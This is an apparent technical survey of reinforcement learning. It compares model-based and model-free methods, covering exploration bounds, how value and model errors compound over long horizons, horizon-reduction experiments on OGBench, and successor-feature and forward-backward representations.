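The high power of H in their guarantee can be reduced. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) lowered the data requirement to H³SA/ε², the same as for one known reward, provided that the number of tasks is at most polynomial in S, A and H and that ε is small enough. The condition on ε is demanding. Even the sharper guarantee in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* has a second term, S²AH⁴/ε, which is smaller than the first only when ε is below 1/(SH). With 1,000 states and 10 steps, that means an error under 0.0001 on a total reward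 of up to 10. At an error of 0.1, the second term raises the data requirement to at least that of the guarantee for every possible reward, while UCBZero's guarantee requires about a tenth as much, ignoring logarithms.

The extra factor of S also depends on treating states as unrelated entries in a table. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers linear MDPs, where the transition probabilities are a linear function of d known features of the state and action. In this setting, exploring without a reward and solving one known reward both take a number of episodes that grows with d², however many states there are. The gap closes partly because solving a single known reward already takes many episodes.

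### Problems that favour the model

In other settings models have a clear advantage. One is the linear quadratic regulator, a textbook control problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and control input, plus noise, and the cost is quadratic. *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2018) compares two ways to estimate the value function of a given controller. One fits the dynamics by least squares and computes the values from the fit, and the other is a version of temporal-difference learning. On a simple family of systems with n state variables, the squared error grows as n² for the model-based method and as n³ for temporal-difference learning.

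Tu and Recht also compared a model-based method with policy gradient for finding a good controller. With n state variables, d control inputs and N trials, the model-based controller's excess cost shrinks as nd/N. Policy gradient adjusts the controller directly from observed costs. To reduce noise, it subtracts a baseline from those costs, and its performance depends on which baseline it uses. For 10 state variables, 5 inputs and 100 steps per trial, the formulas give policy gradient 5 times the model-based controller's excess cost with the best baseline, 1,000 times with a value function as the baseline, and a million times with effectively no baseline. The comparison favors policy gradient by giving it exact baselines, which a real learner would have to estimate.

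These figures leave out constants and apply only as the number of trials goes to infinity, in systems where the objective doesn't penalize control and control can cancel the state completely. Linearity is also built into the learner, which makes the model small. With these dimensions, the model has 150 numbers and the Q-function has 225, whereas in the table the model was 1,000 times larger than the Q-function.

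*Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) proves that a model-free learner can need exponentially more episodes than a model-based one. The proof uses a family of up to 2ᴴ worlds with the same reward and different dynamics, where H is the number of steps in an episode. The model-based learner gets the list of possible worlds and needs a number of episodes that grows only polynomially with H. The model-free learner gets the optimal Q-functions and policies of those worlds, and sees each state only through the numbers these functions assign to it. Unless it uses on the order of 2ᴴ episodes, there is some world in which it has at least a one-in-three chance of ending up with a policy that falls short by half the maximum total reward. For 50 steps, 2ᴴ is about 10¹⁵.

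The gap comes from information that the values leave out. If every function on the list gives two states the same numbers, the model-free learner can't tell those states apart. Sun and colleagues note that a richer set of functions can reveal the state and avoid the bound, and that in a table their definition of model-free places no restriction on the learner. Their model-based learner also relies on a stronger assumption, because its list must contain the true dynamics, while the model-free learner's list need only contain the right values and policies.

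### Simple rules with complicated values

A value function may also be harder to write down than the dynamics that produce it. *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2024) measures this with circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. As the problem grows, the circuits' depth must stay fixed and their number of gates may grow only polynomially.

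In the simplest example, a state is a string of n bits. An action flips the bits at two chosen positions, and the agent gets a reward only in the all-zeros state. Predicting the next state is easy because each output bit is the input bit at the same position, flipped if that position was chosen. A small, shallow circuit can compute all the output bits at once.

The value function is harder to compute. Flipping two bits never changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so the agent can reach all zeros from 110110 in two moves but can never reach it from 110100. A state therefore has positive value exactly when it has an even number of 1s. This is the parity function, which, by a classic theorem, no circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute. Zhu and colleagues extend the result to a broad class of problems called majority MDPs.

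With a small model, the agent doesn't have to store the answer, but it still has to compute it, and that can take a lot of search. With 40 bits, 20 of them set to 1, the goal is ten moves away and each move can flip any of 780 pairs, so a blind search faces about 10²⁹ sequences.

Zhu and colleagues also trained small neural networks to fit the transitions, the rewards and the Q-function in simulated robot tasks such as walking and hopping. The error on the Q-function was consistently the largest. I give this result less weight than the theorem, because they measured the transition error relative to the size of the next state. Over a short time step the next state is close to the current one, so a network can get a low error by copying the current state.

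### What carries over to neural networks

The lower bounds for exploration apply to every algorithm, including those that use neural networks. No architecture can guarantee good policies for every reward in every random, unstructured world with fewer than about H³S²A/ε² episodes. But camera images allow so many possible states that even SA episodes would be impractical to collect. A network that learns from them must rely on similar states behaving similarly, which the tabular worst case rules out. So the factor of 1,000 in the example doesn't predict how much more data a neural world model will need than a neural Q-function.

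Deep agents usually don't explore the way the favourable bounds assume, either. Jin and colleagues point out that, in practice, most standard algorithms rely on simple randomization, which can take exponentially long to reach a distant reward.

The results in favour of models also have limits. A deep Q-network reads the state directly and can represent far more functions than those on the list of Sun and colleagues, so their exponential bound doesn't apply to it as it stands. The parity result concerns circuits that can't add up their inputs, but neural units do add up theirs, and a network with one hidden layer of n units can compute the parity of n bits. Some problems in which each state variable depends on only a few others have a stronger barrier. Sun and colleagues cite work by Allender and others showing that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the optimal policy in such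 problems may not fit in any circuit of polynomial size. That would also rule out deep networks of polynomial size.

Even where a small network for the dynamics exists, none of these theorems guarantees that gradient descent will find it.

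## Do errors grow faster in learned values or in learned models over long tasks?

Replaying old transitions speeds up value learning but can't remove an error that every update reintroduces. These errors add up over a long task, as do the errors of a dynamics model that predicts many steps ahead. In theory, both kinds of error grow at the same rate with the length of the task. In simulated robot tasks of a thousand steps or more, a learned model has done about as well as value learning at moving objects with a robot arm, but has failed completely at walking a humanoid through a large maze.

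### How a small bias adds up

Suppose that training always leaves a network's estimate b above its target. The last move of a task then has an error of b. The move before it copies that error, discounted by γ, and adds another b, which makes b + γb. Far from the end, the error approaches

b + γb + γ²b + … = b / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99 this is 100b. A move 100 steps from the end already has an error of 63b.

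A 50-step target contains only one estimate, discounted by γ⁵⁰. If each update still adds b, the error E satisfies E = b + γ⁵⁰E, so

E = b / (1 − γ⁵⁰)

At γ = 0.99, the 50-step error E is b/(1 − 0.99⁵⁰), or about 2.5b. At γ = 0.999, the one-step error is 1,000b and the 50-step error is about 20b.

These sums assume that all the errors have the same sign. Independent random errors of typical size b would mostly cancel, adding up to only about 7b at γ = 0.99. But Q-learning turns random errors into bias, because its target uses the largest estimate. If ten actions are all worth 0 and each estimate has a random error of typical size 1, the largest of the ten estimates averages about 1.5.

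*Notes on Q-Learning Scalability* explains that repeated updates remove errors from a table of values because each Bellman update of the whole table multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ. A network must also fit the updated values with a function it can represent, and this step can enlarge the errors by more than γ shrinks them. The notes include a test on chains of 2, 8 and 32 steps, using a network large enough to fit the correct values almost exactly. The errors were larger and less stable on longer chains, though the test used only one training run per chain.

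Long tasks also leave less room for error in learned values. If a goal worth 1 is 1,000 steps away and the discount factor γ is 0.999, the best move is worth about 0.37. A move that wastes one step is worth only about 0.0004 less, so a tiny error can make the worse move look better.

### Park's test with a billion transitions

Seohong Park, a UC Berkeley researcher, argued in the 2025 blog post *Q-learning is not yet scalable* that this bias stops Q-learning from solving tasks with more than about 100 meaningful decisions, even with more data and larger networks. Park noted that the best-known successes of reinforcement learning, such as AlphaGo and the training of language models to reason, don't depend on one-step TD learning, but called that evidence anecdotal and turned to experiments.

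Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, first isolated the effect with an artificial task called a combination lock. The states form a line. In each state, the correct one of two actions moves the agent forward, and the other sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end, so the true value of a state is minus the number of steps left.

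One experiment compared Q-learning with one-step and 64-step targets on lines of 256 to 4,096 states, without discounting. On the longest line, a bias of b per update would add up to about 4,096b with one-step targets and 64b with 64-step targets. The two networks fitted their own targets about equally well, but the one-step network's values were much further from the truth, and its errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target updates helped little or not at all. However, half of the 64-step network's recorded segments consisted of 64 correct actions in a row, an advantage that real data rarely offer.

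The main study used four simulated robot tasks from OGBench, a benchmark for agents that must reach a given goal state. In one, a robot arm rearranges eight cubes. In two others, the arm solves a "Lights Out" puzzle with 20 or 24 buttons, where each press also switches neighbouring buttons. In the fourth, a humanoid walks through a giant maze. Scripts carried out random motions, chosen without using the test goals, and recorded up to a billion transitions per task, 1,000 times the usual amount. The agents learned offline (only from these recordings) and received exact positions instead of camera images.

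The study tests whether value learning can handle long tasks even when data are plentiful and the training signal covers many tasks. It doesn't test the complaint that single-task rewards waste experience, because the recordings had no rewards attached and each agent trained on many goals.

The first tests used four standard algorithms. One imitated the recorded actions, and two, IQL and SAC+BC, used one-step TD learning. The fourth, CRL, learned from the recordings which states tend to lead to which goals, without bootstrapping. All four scored zero on the cubes at every dataset size. On the two puzzles, IQL and SAC+BC scored between 12% and 20% whether they had 10 million transitions or a billion.

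Park and colleagues then tried nine changes to the standard setup, mostly on SAC+BC. The changes included networks of up to 591 million parameters, Transformers, a more flexible policy, ten Q-networks instead of two, and training for five times as long. Some helped in the maze, but none substantially improved results across the tasks. The researchers acknowledge that a still larger network with a lower learning rate might do better, though the largest they tried took eight days to train.

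Shortening the horizon helped much more. One way was to replace SAC+BC's one-step targets with 25-step targets in the puzzles and 50-step targets elsewhere. The other was to split the policy in two, so that one network picks a subgoal 25 or 50 steps ahead and another chooses the actions to reach it. The paper's own method, SHARSA, combines the two. An imitation network proposes 32 subgoals, a value function trained on multi-step targets picks the best one, and another imitation network chooses the actions to reach it.

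The table gives success rates at the end of training, with a billion transitions for the cubes and puzzles and 100 million for the maze.

| Task | SAC+BC, one-step targets | SAC+BC, multi-step targets | Imitation with subgoals | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 27% | 21% |
| 20-button puzzle | 16% | 71% | 5% | 96% |
| 24-button puzzle | 16% | 36% | 4% | 71% |
| Humanoid maze | 36% | 91% | 27% | 53% |

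The puzzle and maze results fit Park's account, since changing only the length of the target raised success by 20 to 55 percentage points. CRL, which doesn't bootstrap, also did well in the maze, with 76% success, although its results varied widely between training runs.

The cube results fit this explanation less well. Multi-step targets left the score at zero, and the best result came from imitation without a value function. Park and colleagues suggest that distant goals also make the policy harder to learn. Even with perfect values, a network must learn which action suits each goal, and this gets more complicated as goals move further away. So the cube results support splitting up long tasks, but they are not evidence that value bias was the obstacle. More data didn't always help either, as SHARSA's score on the cubes fell from 36% with 100 million transitions to 21% with a billion.

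### Was the data missing something?

A sceptic could say that algorithms fail at long tasks because the recordings don't cover them. Eight cubes can be arranged in far more ways than two cubes can, and no algorithm can learn reliably about situations unlike any in its data.

Park and colleagues anticipated this concern. They removed test goals that might require the agent to go beyond its data, and ran the same scripts on easier versions of the tasks, with two cubes or 16 buttons. The standard algorithms generally learned well from those recordings, which shows that the scripts perform useful motions but doesn't prove that the recordings cover the harder tasks. The 24-button task has about 17 million on/off patterns, compared with 65,536 for 16 buttons. A billion transitions contain about 10 million separate motions, so the recordings can include at most about two-thirds of the 24-button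 patterns.

The comparison between target lengths is better evidence. On the 20-button puzzle, one-step and multi-step SAC+BC used the same data and network size. SHARSA reached 96% with those data, so they must have contained enough to solve the puzzle. In the combination lock, the one-step learner's data covered every action in every state equally, and it still went wrong. But no method solved one of the five test goals in the 24-button puzzle at any dataset size, and missing data remains a possible explanation for that goal.

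Longer targets can also lose information, because a good action looks bad when poor ones follow it in the recording. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies three ways in which shortening the horizon can make it impossible to find the best policy from the data. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their multi-step methods assume nearly optimal behaviour over short stretches. That was reasonable for their scripts, which moved purposefully from one random goal to the next, but it would be riskier with recordings of a clumsy agent.

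### How model errors compound

To predict 100 steps ahead, an agent usually feeds each predicted state back into its model as the next input, so every mistake affects all later predictions.

The standard result on this is the simulation lemma. Suppose that for every state and action, the model puts at most a share ε of the probability on the wrong next states. If the true chances are 80% and 20% and the model gives 79% and 21%, ε is 0.01. Suppose also that rewards lie between 0 and R and that the agent knows them exactly. Then for any policy, the value computed in the model differs from the true value by at most

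γεR / (1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the size of a single mistake. When the model puts probability on the wrong next state, that state's value can differ from the correct one's by as much as the whole range of values, R/(1 − γ). The other factor comes from adding up the discounted mistakes, since the model makes one at every step.

With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, values lie between 0 and 100. If ε is 0.001, the value can be off by at most 9.9. If ε is 0.01, the limit is 99, which is almost the whole range.

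The lemma doesn't greatly overstate the error for small ε. For example, an agent that earns 1 at every step forever has a true value of 100. If its model wrongly predicts a 1-in-1,000 chance per step of falling into a pit with no reward, the value in the model is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or about 91, so the error is about 9. Planning with the model can lose twice as much value, because the model may overestimate the value of the chosen policy and underestimate that of the best one.

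The square gives models a factor of 10,000, against 100 for values, but the two factors aren't directly comparable because ε is a probability and b is an amount of value. A model error of ε can cause a value error of up to γεR/(1 − γ) at each step, and substituting that amount for b in b/(1 − γ) gives the simulation lemma. A longer horizon therefore doesn't favour either approach by itself. The comparison depends on the size of the error at each step and whether more data reduces it. Here the model's fixed training targets are an advantage, which Park's blog post gives as a reason to try learning a model first and then training a policy inside it.

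The lemma is no help with a deterministic robot whose position is a continuous number. A prediction that is off by a millimetre puts all the probability on a wrong state, so ε is 1. For such systems it is better to measure errors as distances. Suppose the model adds an error of δ at each step, and the real system multiplies any small difference between two states by up to L. After k steps, the prediction can be off by

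δ (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

With δ = 0.001 and 100 steps, the limit is about 0.01 if L is 0.9, 0.1 if L is 1, and 138 if L is 1.1. So a model with the same one-step accuracy in two systems can be useful over 100 steps in only one of them.

### Covering the distance in fewer steps

An agent that trains a value function on imagined rollouts is exposed to both kinds of error. Shorter rollouts give the model's errors less time to grow but rely more heavily on biased value estimates. DreamerV3 compromises by using 16-step rollouts.

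*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of the trade-off with a model that takes ten actions at once and predicts the state after the tenth. Ten calls to the model cover 100 steps, and the agent uses the value estimate only at the end. At γ = 0.99, that would cut the accumulated value bias from 100b to about 1.6b. The agent chooses among groups of ten actions proposed by an imitation network, which keeps it away from unfamiliar actions that may look good only because the model is wrong about their results.

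In experiments on a 20-button puzzle, an ordinary one-step model's errors diverged over 100 steps, while models that predicted the outcome of longer groups of actions at once had much smaller errors. Groups that were too long hurt performance, because the outcome of many actions is hard to predict at once. With 100 million transitions, the full method, MAC, solved 99% of the 20-button puzzles and 30% of the cube tasks. Earlier model-based methods scored 0% or 1% on both.

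MAC scored 0% in the giant humanoid maze, while SAC+BC with multi-step targets scored 82% in the same comparison. Park and colleagues attribute MAC's failure to contact with the ground, which makes motion change abruptly and model errors build up quickly. This corresponds to a large L in the distance formula.

MAC's lead over SHARSA on the cubes may depend on how long SHARSA was trained. Park and colleagues list SHARSA at 91% on the 20-button puzzle and 19% on the cubes, both below MAC, but these are the earlier study's scores after one million training steps. After five million steps on the same amount of data, SHARSA reached 96% and 36%.

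Grouping actions can also help value learning without a model. In *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025), the Q-function gives a single score to a short sequence of actions. The rewards recorded during that sequence come from exactly the actions being scored, so a multi-step target no longer undervalues a good first action because poor ones followed it. The drawback is that the agent commits to several actions before it chooses again.

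Park (2025), in *RL without TD learning*, objects that n-step targets only divide the number of backups by n, so errors still build up over a long enough task. Increasing n also makes the targets noisier and more dependent on the quality of the recorded actions. Park instead proposes learning values by divide and conquer, using a method that Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025) developed in *Transitive RL* for reaching goals in deterministic worlds.

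If a goal g is d steps from a state s, the value of reaching it is γᵈ. When the shortest path from s to g passes through a state w, the lengths of the two halves add, so their values multiply:

V(s, g) = V(s, w) × V(w, g)

For any other w, the product is smaller, so the agent can search for the w that makes it largest. It can combine the values of single steps into values of two-step paths, then combine those into values of four-step paths, and ten doublings cover 1,024 steps. One-step TD learning needs about 1,024 sequential updates to cover the same distance.

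Searching every state for the best subgoal w would select overestimated values, just as Q-learning's maximum does. Transitive RL therefore considers only states that lie between s and g on the same recorded trip. It also replaces the strict maximum with a training loss that favours better choices of w. When Park and colleagues drew subgoals at random from elsewhere, performance fell substantially.

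With a billion transitions, Transitive RL solved 97% of the 20-button puzzles, 51% of the 24-button puzzles and 79% of the humanoid mazes. One-step TD learning solved 19%, 13% and 3%, and learning directly from the recorded distances, without bootstrapping, solved 47%, 37% and 79%. Transitive RL also matched the best n-step TD method on each task, which the researchers found by trying six values of n from 1 to 100. Its practical advantage over a well-tuned n-step method is that it doesn't require choosing n.

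Divide and conquer covers a path of 1,024 steps in ten doublings, but it still makes 1,023 joins. If every join adds the same error to the estimated distance, the total is about the same as with one-step TD learning. If each estimate is instead off by a fraction ε of its length, divide and conquer gives a total error of 10ε of the distance, compared with about 512ε for one-step TD learning. Transitive RL's training loss gives more weight to short stretches, which should help to keep the early errors small.

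A 2026 follow-up, *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, changes the order of the updates. Transitive RL picks a random subgoal within a stretch, so it may build a long path from halves that the network hasn't learned yet. The follow-up instead splits each stretch at its midpoint until only single steps remain, then trains the short pieces before the longer ones that depend on them. According to Park's account of the method, extending divide and conquer to ordinary rewards and environments with randomness is still an open problem.

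## Can value learning itself be rebuilt around future states?

Q-learning uses the next state only to look up a value, but the Bellman equation works for any quantity that adds up over time, including visits to a state. An agent can therefore learn how often it will visit each state. Given a reward, it can turn those visits into values with a single multiplication, without planning or new experience. However, the visits depend on the agent's policy, and a new reward usually calls for a new policy.

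### Counting future visits

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed the successor representation, which describes each state by the states that tend to follow it. States with similar futures therefore get similar descriptions.

To derive it, fix a policy and let P be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under that policy. Let r list the reward for being in each state. The values are the reward now, plus the discounted reward one step later, and so on:

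V = r + γPr + γ²P²r + …

Taking r out of the sum gives V = Mr, where

M = I + γP + γ²P² + …

and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying M by γP produces every term of the sum except the first, so M = I + γPM, and therefore

M = (I − γP)⁻¹

The entry M(s, x) is the discounted number of visits to x for an agent that starts in s, counting the present moment. In this version, the agent receives the reward for the state it occupies, whereas in the small world of the earlier sections it receives the reward on arrival.

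In a simple chain of three states, X leads to Y, Y leads to Z, and the agent stays in Z forever. If the agent starts in X and γ = 0.9, its visit to X counts as 1 and its visit to Y, one step later, counts as 0.9. From the second step on it is always in Z, which adds 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 0.81/(1 − 0.9) = 8.1. The last two columns of the table give the values under two different rewards.

| Start | Visits to X | Visits to Y | Visits to Z | Value if Z pays 1 | Value if Y pays 2 and Z pays 0.5 |
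|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 5.85 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

Recomputing the values for the second reward took one product per row. For X it is 2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 8.1 = 5.85. *Reward Bases* points out that an agent that has stored M can correct its values as soon as the reward changes. Q-learning would have to pass the new reward back along the chain.

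The agent doesn't need to know P to learn M. After a move from s to s′, it updates the whole row for s:

M(s, ·) ← (1 − α) M(s, ·) + α [1ₛ + γ M(s′, ·)]

Here 1ₛ is a row with a 1 at s and 0 elsewhere. This is temporal-difference learning with a row of visits in place of one number, so the agent learns from every transition, even one that earns no reward. That partly answers LeCun's complaint about the thin signal. But the table is large. For 1,000 states it has a million entries. If the agent keeps a separate row for each of ten actions in every state, it has 10 million, as many as the dynamics table needs.

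### Changed rewards and changed routes

Suppose a shortcut opens from X straight to Z, where the reward is 1. An agent that takes it gets no reward in X and reaches Z, which has a value of 10, one step later, so the value of X is now 0.9 × 10 = 9. The stored row for X still gives 8.1 because it is based on visits along the old route.

One trip through the shortcut, with a learning rate of 1, replaces the row for X with 1, 0, 9. But if another state W leads to X, the stored value of W stays at 7.29 until the agent passes through W again or replays that move, even though the correct value is now 8.1. A planner would add the shortcut to its dynamics model and get both values right immediately. So the successor representation adapts to a changed route as slowly as Q-learning, although it adapts to a changed reward as well as a planner does.

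In one experiment, psychologists tried both changes on 58 people, who each played 20 games. In each game, participants first watched sequences of three images that led to rewards and indicated which starting image was better. The experimenters then showed them only the later parts of the sequences. In some games they had swapped the rewards at the two ends, and in others they had swapped the links from the middle images to the ends. Participants did not see the starting images again until the final question. Both changes had the same effect on the true values of those images.

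Participants changed their preferences more after a change of rewards than after a change of links (p < 0.01), and hardly at all in control games, where nothing changed. They also took longer to answer after a change of links. Q-learning predicts no adjustment in either case, because the participants never travelled the whole route again, while a planner predicts equal adjustment in both. A pure successor representation predicts no adjustment after a change of links, but people did adjust somewhat. The experimenters concluded that people combine stored predictions of future visits with some planning.

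A person who plans with a full model but learns rewards faster than routes might behave the same way. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, a later study that ran this kind of test on 130 low-risk drinkers, simulated such a planner with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. To separate the two explanations, the original experimenters added a condition to a second experiment, in which people chose their way through the rooms of a castle. Only the rewards changed, but the change made a different choice best in the middle room. A planner that learns rewards quickly should adapt to this, but a person relying on stored visits should not, because those visits are based on the old choice. In the second experiment, people again adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed links.

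Neuroscientists have another reason to like the idea. According to *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, ordinary temporal-difference learning can produce some of the flexibility of planning if its input is a successor representation. The brain might therefore not need separate systems for temporal-difference learning and planning.

### From states to features

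A table of visits is no use when every camera image is new. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, count features of a transition instead of states. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d features:

r = φ · w

Here φ holds the features and w the weights, which describe the task. The successor features ψ are the expected discounted sums of φ under a policy π, and they satisfy a Bellman equation with φ in place of the reward:

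ψ(s, a) = φ + γ ψ(s′, π(s′))

The Q-function is then Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w. For a new task, the agent only has to estimate w, by regressing rewards on features.

The small world needs only three features: arriving at C, at F and at G. An agent that has just discovered G moves from A to E. Its successor features for moving from A to B are 0.9, 0 and 0, since C is one step further on. For moving from A to E they are 0, 0.9 and 0.81. With the original rewards of 1, −1 and 10, moving to B is worth 0.9 and moving to E is worth −0.9 + 8.1 = 7.2. When C and G swap rewards, the same features give the correct new values, 9 and −0.09, so the agent moves to B instead.

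The stored features for the move from D to A are 0, 0.81 and 0.729, which are correct only if the agent turns to E when it gets to A. Under the new rewards, they give the move a value of −0.081, but the correct value is 8.1. If D had another exit worth 1, the agent would take it and miss the better route, even though it would have turned the right way at A.

Barreto and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping the successor features of several old policies. To choose an action, the agent evaluates it under each stored policy with the new weights, and uses the highest result. If the agent had also stored a policy that turns to B, that policy's features for the move from D to A would be 0.81, 0 and 0, and the agent would find the value 8.1. Barreto and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement. They prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored one, apart from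 a loss of at most

2ε / (1 − γ)

where ε is the largest error in the stored values. It can be strictly better than all of them, because the agent can follow one old policy in some states and another elsewhere. A second theorem limits how far the result falls short of the best possible policy. The limit grows with the distance between the new task's weights and the nearest weights the agent has trained on, so the method promises little for a task unlike all the old ones.

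In the first experiment, an agent moved through four rooms, picking up good objects and avoiding bad ones on the way to a goal. The rewards for three classes of objects changed every 20,000 steps, giving 250 tasks in total. A method that reuses old policies achieved roughly twice the average return of Q-learning, and successor features more than doubled that method's return. One version of the agent learned its features from the first 20 tasks instead of being given them, and it seemed to reach good performance sooner.

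The second experiment is weaker evidence of transfer. A simulated two-joint arm trained to reach four targets also got better at reaching eight others it had never trained on. But its features were the negative distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had built the test tasks into the features.

Choosing features remains the main difficulty. If no weighting of the features reproduces the new reward, the agent optimises a different reward. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) proves some guarantees for such tasks too, and shows that the rewards of the training tasks can serve as the features.

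### General value functions and the Hope function

Each successor feature is a general value function, which Sutton and colleagues introduced earlier. A general value function is a value function in which any signal, such as a sensor reading, can replace the reward. According to Barreto and colleagues, Sutton's group hypothesized that an agent can express its knowledge of the world as many such predictions. This hypothesis leaves open which signals an agent should predict. Successor features offer one criterion, which is to choose signals that help reproduce rewards.

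*World Value Functions* (Nangue Tasse, Rosman and James, 2022) describes another approach, in which the agent treats every state where an episode has ended as a possible goal. It learns a value for each combination of state, action and goal, and gives itself a large penalty for ending anywhere but the goal. Suppose each step gives a reward of −0.1 and finishing at the goal gives 10. A goal 20 steps away then has a value of 10 − 2 = 8. If a new task gives only 3 there, the agent replaces the 10 with 3 and gets a new value of 3 − 2 = 1. It does this for every goal and heads for the one with the highest value.

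The method assumes a deterministic world and tasks that differ only in the reward for finishing. In a four-room grid, the agent learned its first task with less experience than ordinary Q-learning, although it had many more values to learn. Nangue Tasse and colleagues suspect that the agent needed less experience because aiming for different goals makes it explore better. If so, the comparison shows little about the value function itself. Like Letcher and colleagues, they prove that values for all goals determine the transitions.

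The Hope function is the richer table from the online discussion, which keeps F's −0.9 and G's 8.1 apart for the move from A to E. Hope(s, a) is a list with one entry for each state, and it obeys

Hope(s, a) = r(s′) 1ₛ′ + γ Hope(s′, a′)

where a′ is the best known action in s′. Each entry is the discounted number of visits to a state multiplied by that state's reward, and the entries add up to the Q-value. So the Hope function amounts to successor features for the best known policy, with one feature for each rewarding state and the weights already multiplied in.

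Multiplying by the rewards early loses information. After the swap, an agent that remembers the old rewards can divide them out, since 8.1/10 = 0.81 is the discounted number of visits to G. But the old reward at E was zero, so its entry is zero however often the agent passes through it. If a later task puts a reward at E, the agent can't tell from the list whether it goes there. The Hope function also depends on the old policy.

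The proposer wanted the weighting to point the agent at results worth pursuing rather than things that merely happen. The list would serve as the target for a policy that takes a desired outcome as its input. A companion Result function would predict what the agent actually gets when it asks for outcome w. After receiving r in a step, the agent would ask for (w − r)/γ from then on. The proposer expected this function to stay accurate through many changes of policy, but had not tested either idea.

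### Telling real futures from random ones

An agent can also estimate future visits without bootstrapping. In contrastive learning, a network is given a state and trained to score a later state from the same recorded trajectory above states drawn at random from the data. The number of steps to the later state is random, and its probability shrinks by the discount factor with each extra step. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the score shows how much more often than chance one state follows another. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) shows that a common form of this loss approximately factorises the visit table of the policy that collected the data.

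To reach a goal, an agent takes the action with the highest score for that goal. CRL, one of the methods in Park's study, works this way. Its training targets contain no estimates, so they can't pass on a bias. But the method needs whole recorded trips, and its scores can be noisy because each depends on where a trip happened to go. It also doesn't join separate trips, which is how Q-learning found 0.81 for the move from D to A.

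### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, removed the hand-made features and the library of old policies. They trained one network to produce a policy for each list z of d numbers, and a second network to turn any reward into the z whose policy suits that reward.

The forward network F takes a state, an action and z. The backward network B takes a state that the agent might visit later. Training makes their product match the discounted visits under the policy π_z, relative to how often each state x appears in the data, ρ(x):

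M(s, a, x) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(x) ρ(x)

The policy π_z picks the action with the largest F(s, a, z) · z. To use the networks for a reward r, the agent averages r(x)B(x) over recorded states. Calling this average z_r, the value of any policy π_z under the reward is

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, x) r(x) = F(s, a, z) · z_r

If the agent sets z to z_r, its policy picks the action that maximizes its own Q-function, F(s, a, z_r) · z_r. Such a policy is optimal because it satisfies the Bellman equation for the best possible policy. Touati and Ollivier prove that this holds for every bounded reward if the product is exact. According to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), simpler versions that do not tie z to the reward may need a computationally intensive search for the right policy when the reward arrives.

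Touati, Rapin and Ollivier train the networks with the following loss, apart from some smaller terms:

L(F, B) = E[(F(s, a, z) · B(x) − γ F̄(s′, π_z(s′), z) · B̄(x))²] − 2 E[F(s, a, z) · B(s′)]

The transition from s to s′ comes from the recordings, x is an unrelated recorded state, and z is random. F̄ and B̄ are slowly updated copies of the networks, as in deep Q-learning. The loss comes from the Bellman equation for visits, which here counts from the next state:

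M(s, a, x) = P(x | s, a) + γ M(s′, π_z(s′), x), averaged over s′

Dividing by ρ(x) leaves an unknown ratio, P(x | s, a)/ρ(x). But when the squared error is multiplied out, the ratio matters only where it multiplies F · B(x), averaged over states x drawn from ρ. The two ρ's cancel, leaving the average of F · B at the observed next state. This is the second term of the loss, and it raises that state's score. The first term keeps all the scores consistent from one step to the next, and neither term uses a reward.

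With γ = 0 and no z, the forward-backward loss fits the one-step dynamics, and a larger γ makes the same networks predict further ahead. Touati and colleagues explain that predicting further ahead works better when d is small. In a physical system the next state is always close to the current one, so different patterns of movement look almost alike over one step. Suppose one pattern shrinks to 0.9 of its size at each step and another to 0.99. The one-step table gives them almost equal weight, but a visit table with γ = 0.99 gives them weights of about 9 and 50. A network that can represent only a few patterns can then learn the ones that matter most.

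This method can represent quite complicated tasks. Touati and Ollivier subtracted a weighted sum of the backward outputs for forbidden places from the output for a target, B(target) − λ ΣB(forbidden), and the agent reached the target while avoiding those places. Adding B for two targets sent it to the nearer one. An agent trained only to reach single goals can't do either task. The method matched versions of deep Q-learning trained to reach goals on ordinary goal-reaching in two mazes, a simulated robot arm and Ms. Pac-Man, provided d was large enough.

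### Scores on unseen rewards

Touati and colleagues ran a broader test on 13 simulated tasks, including reaching goals in a maze and making a walker stand, run or flip. The agents learned from recordings without rewards, then received 10,000 samples of each task's reward, or the goal itself in the maze. The researchers compared them with TD3, a standard value-learning method, trained separately on each task with the same recordings and that task's rewards. The forward-backward agent reached 81% of TD3's performance on average, over three sets of recordings and ten random seeds, without having to be retrained for each task.

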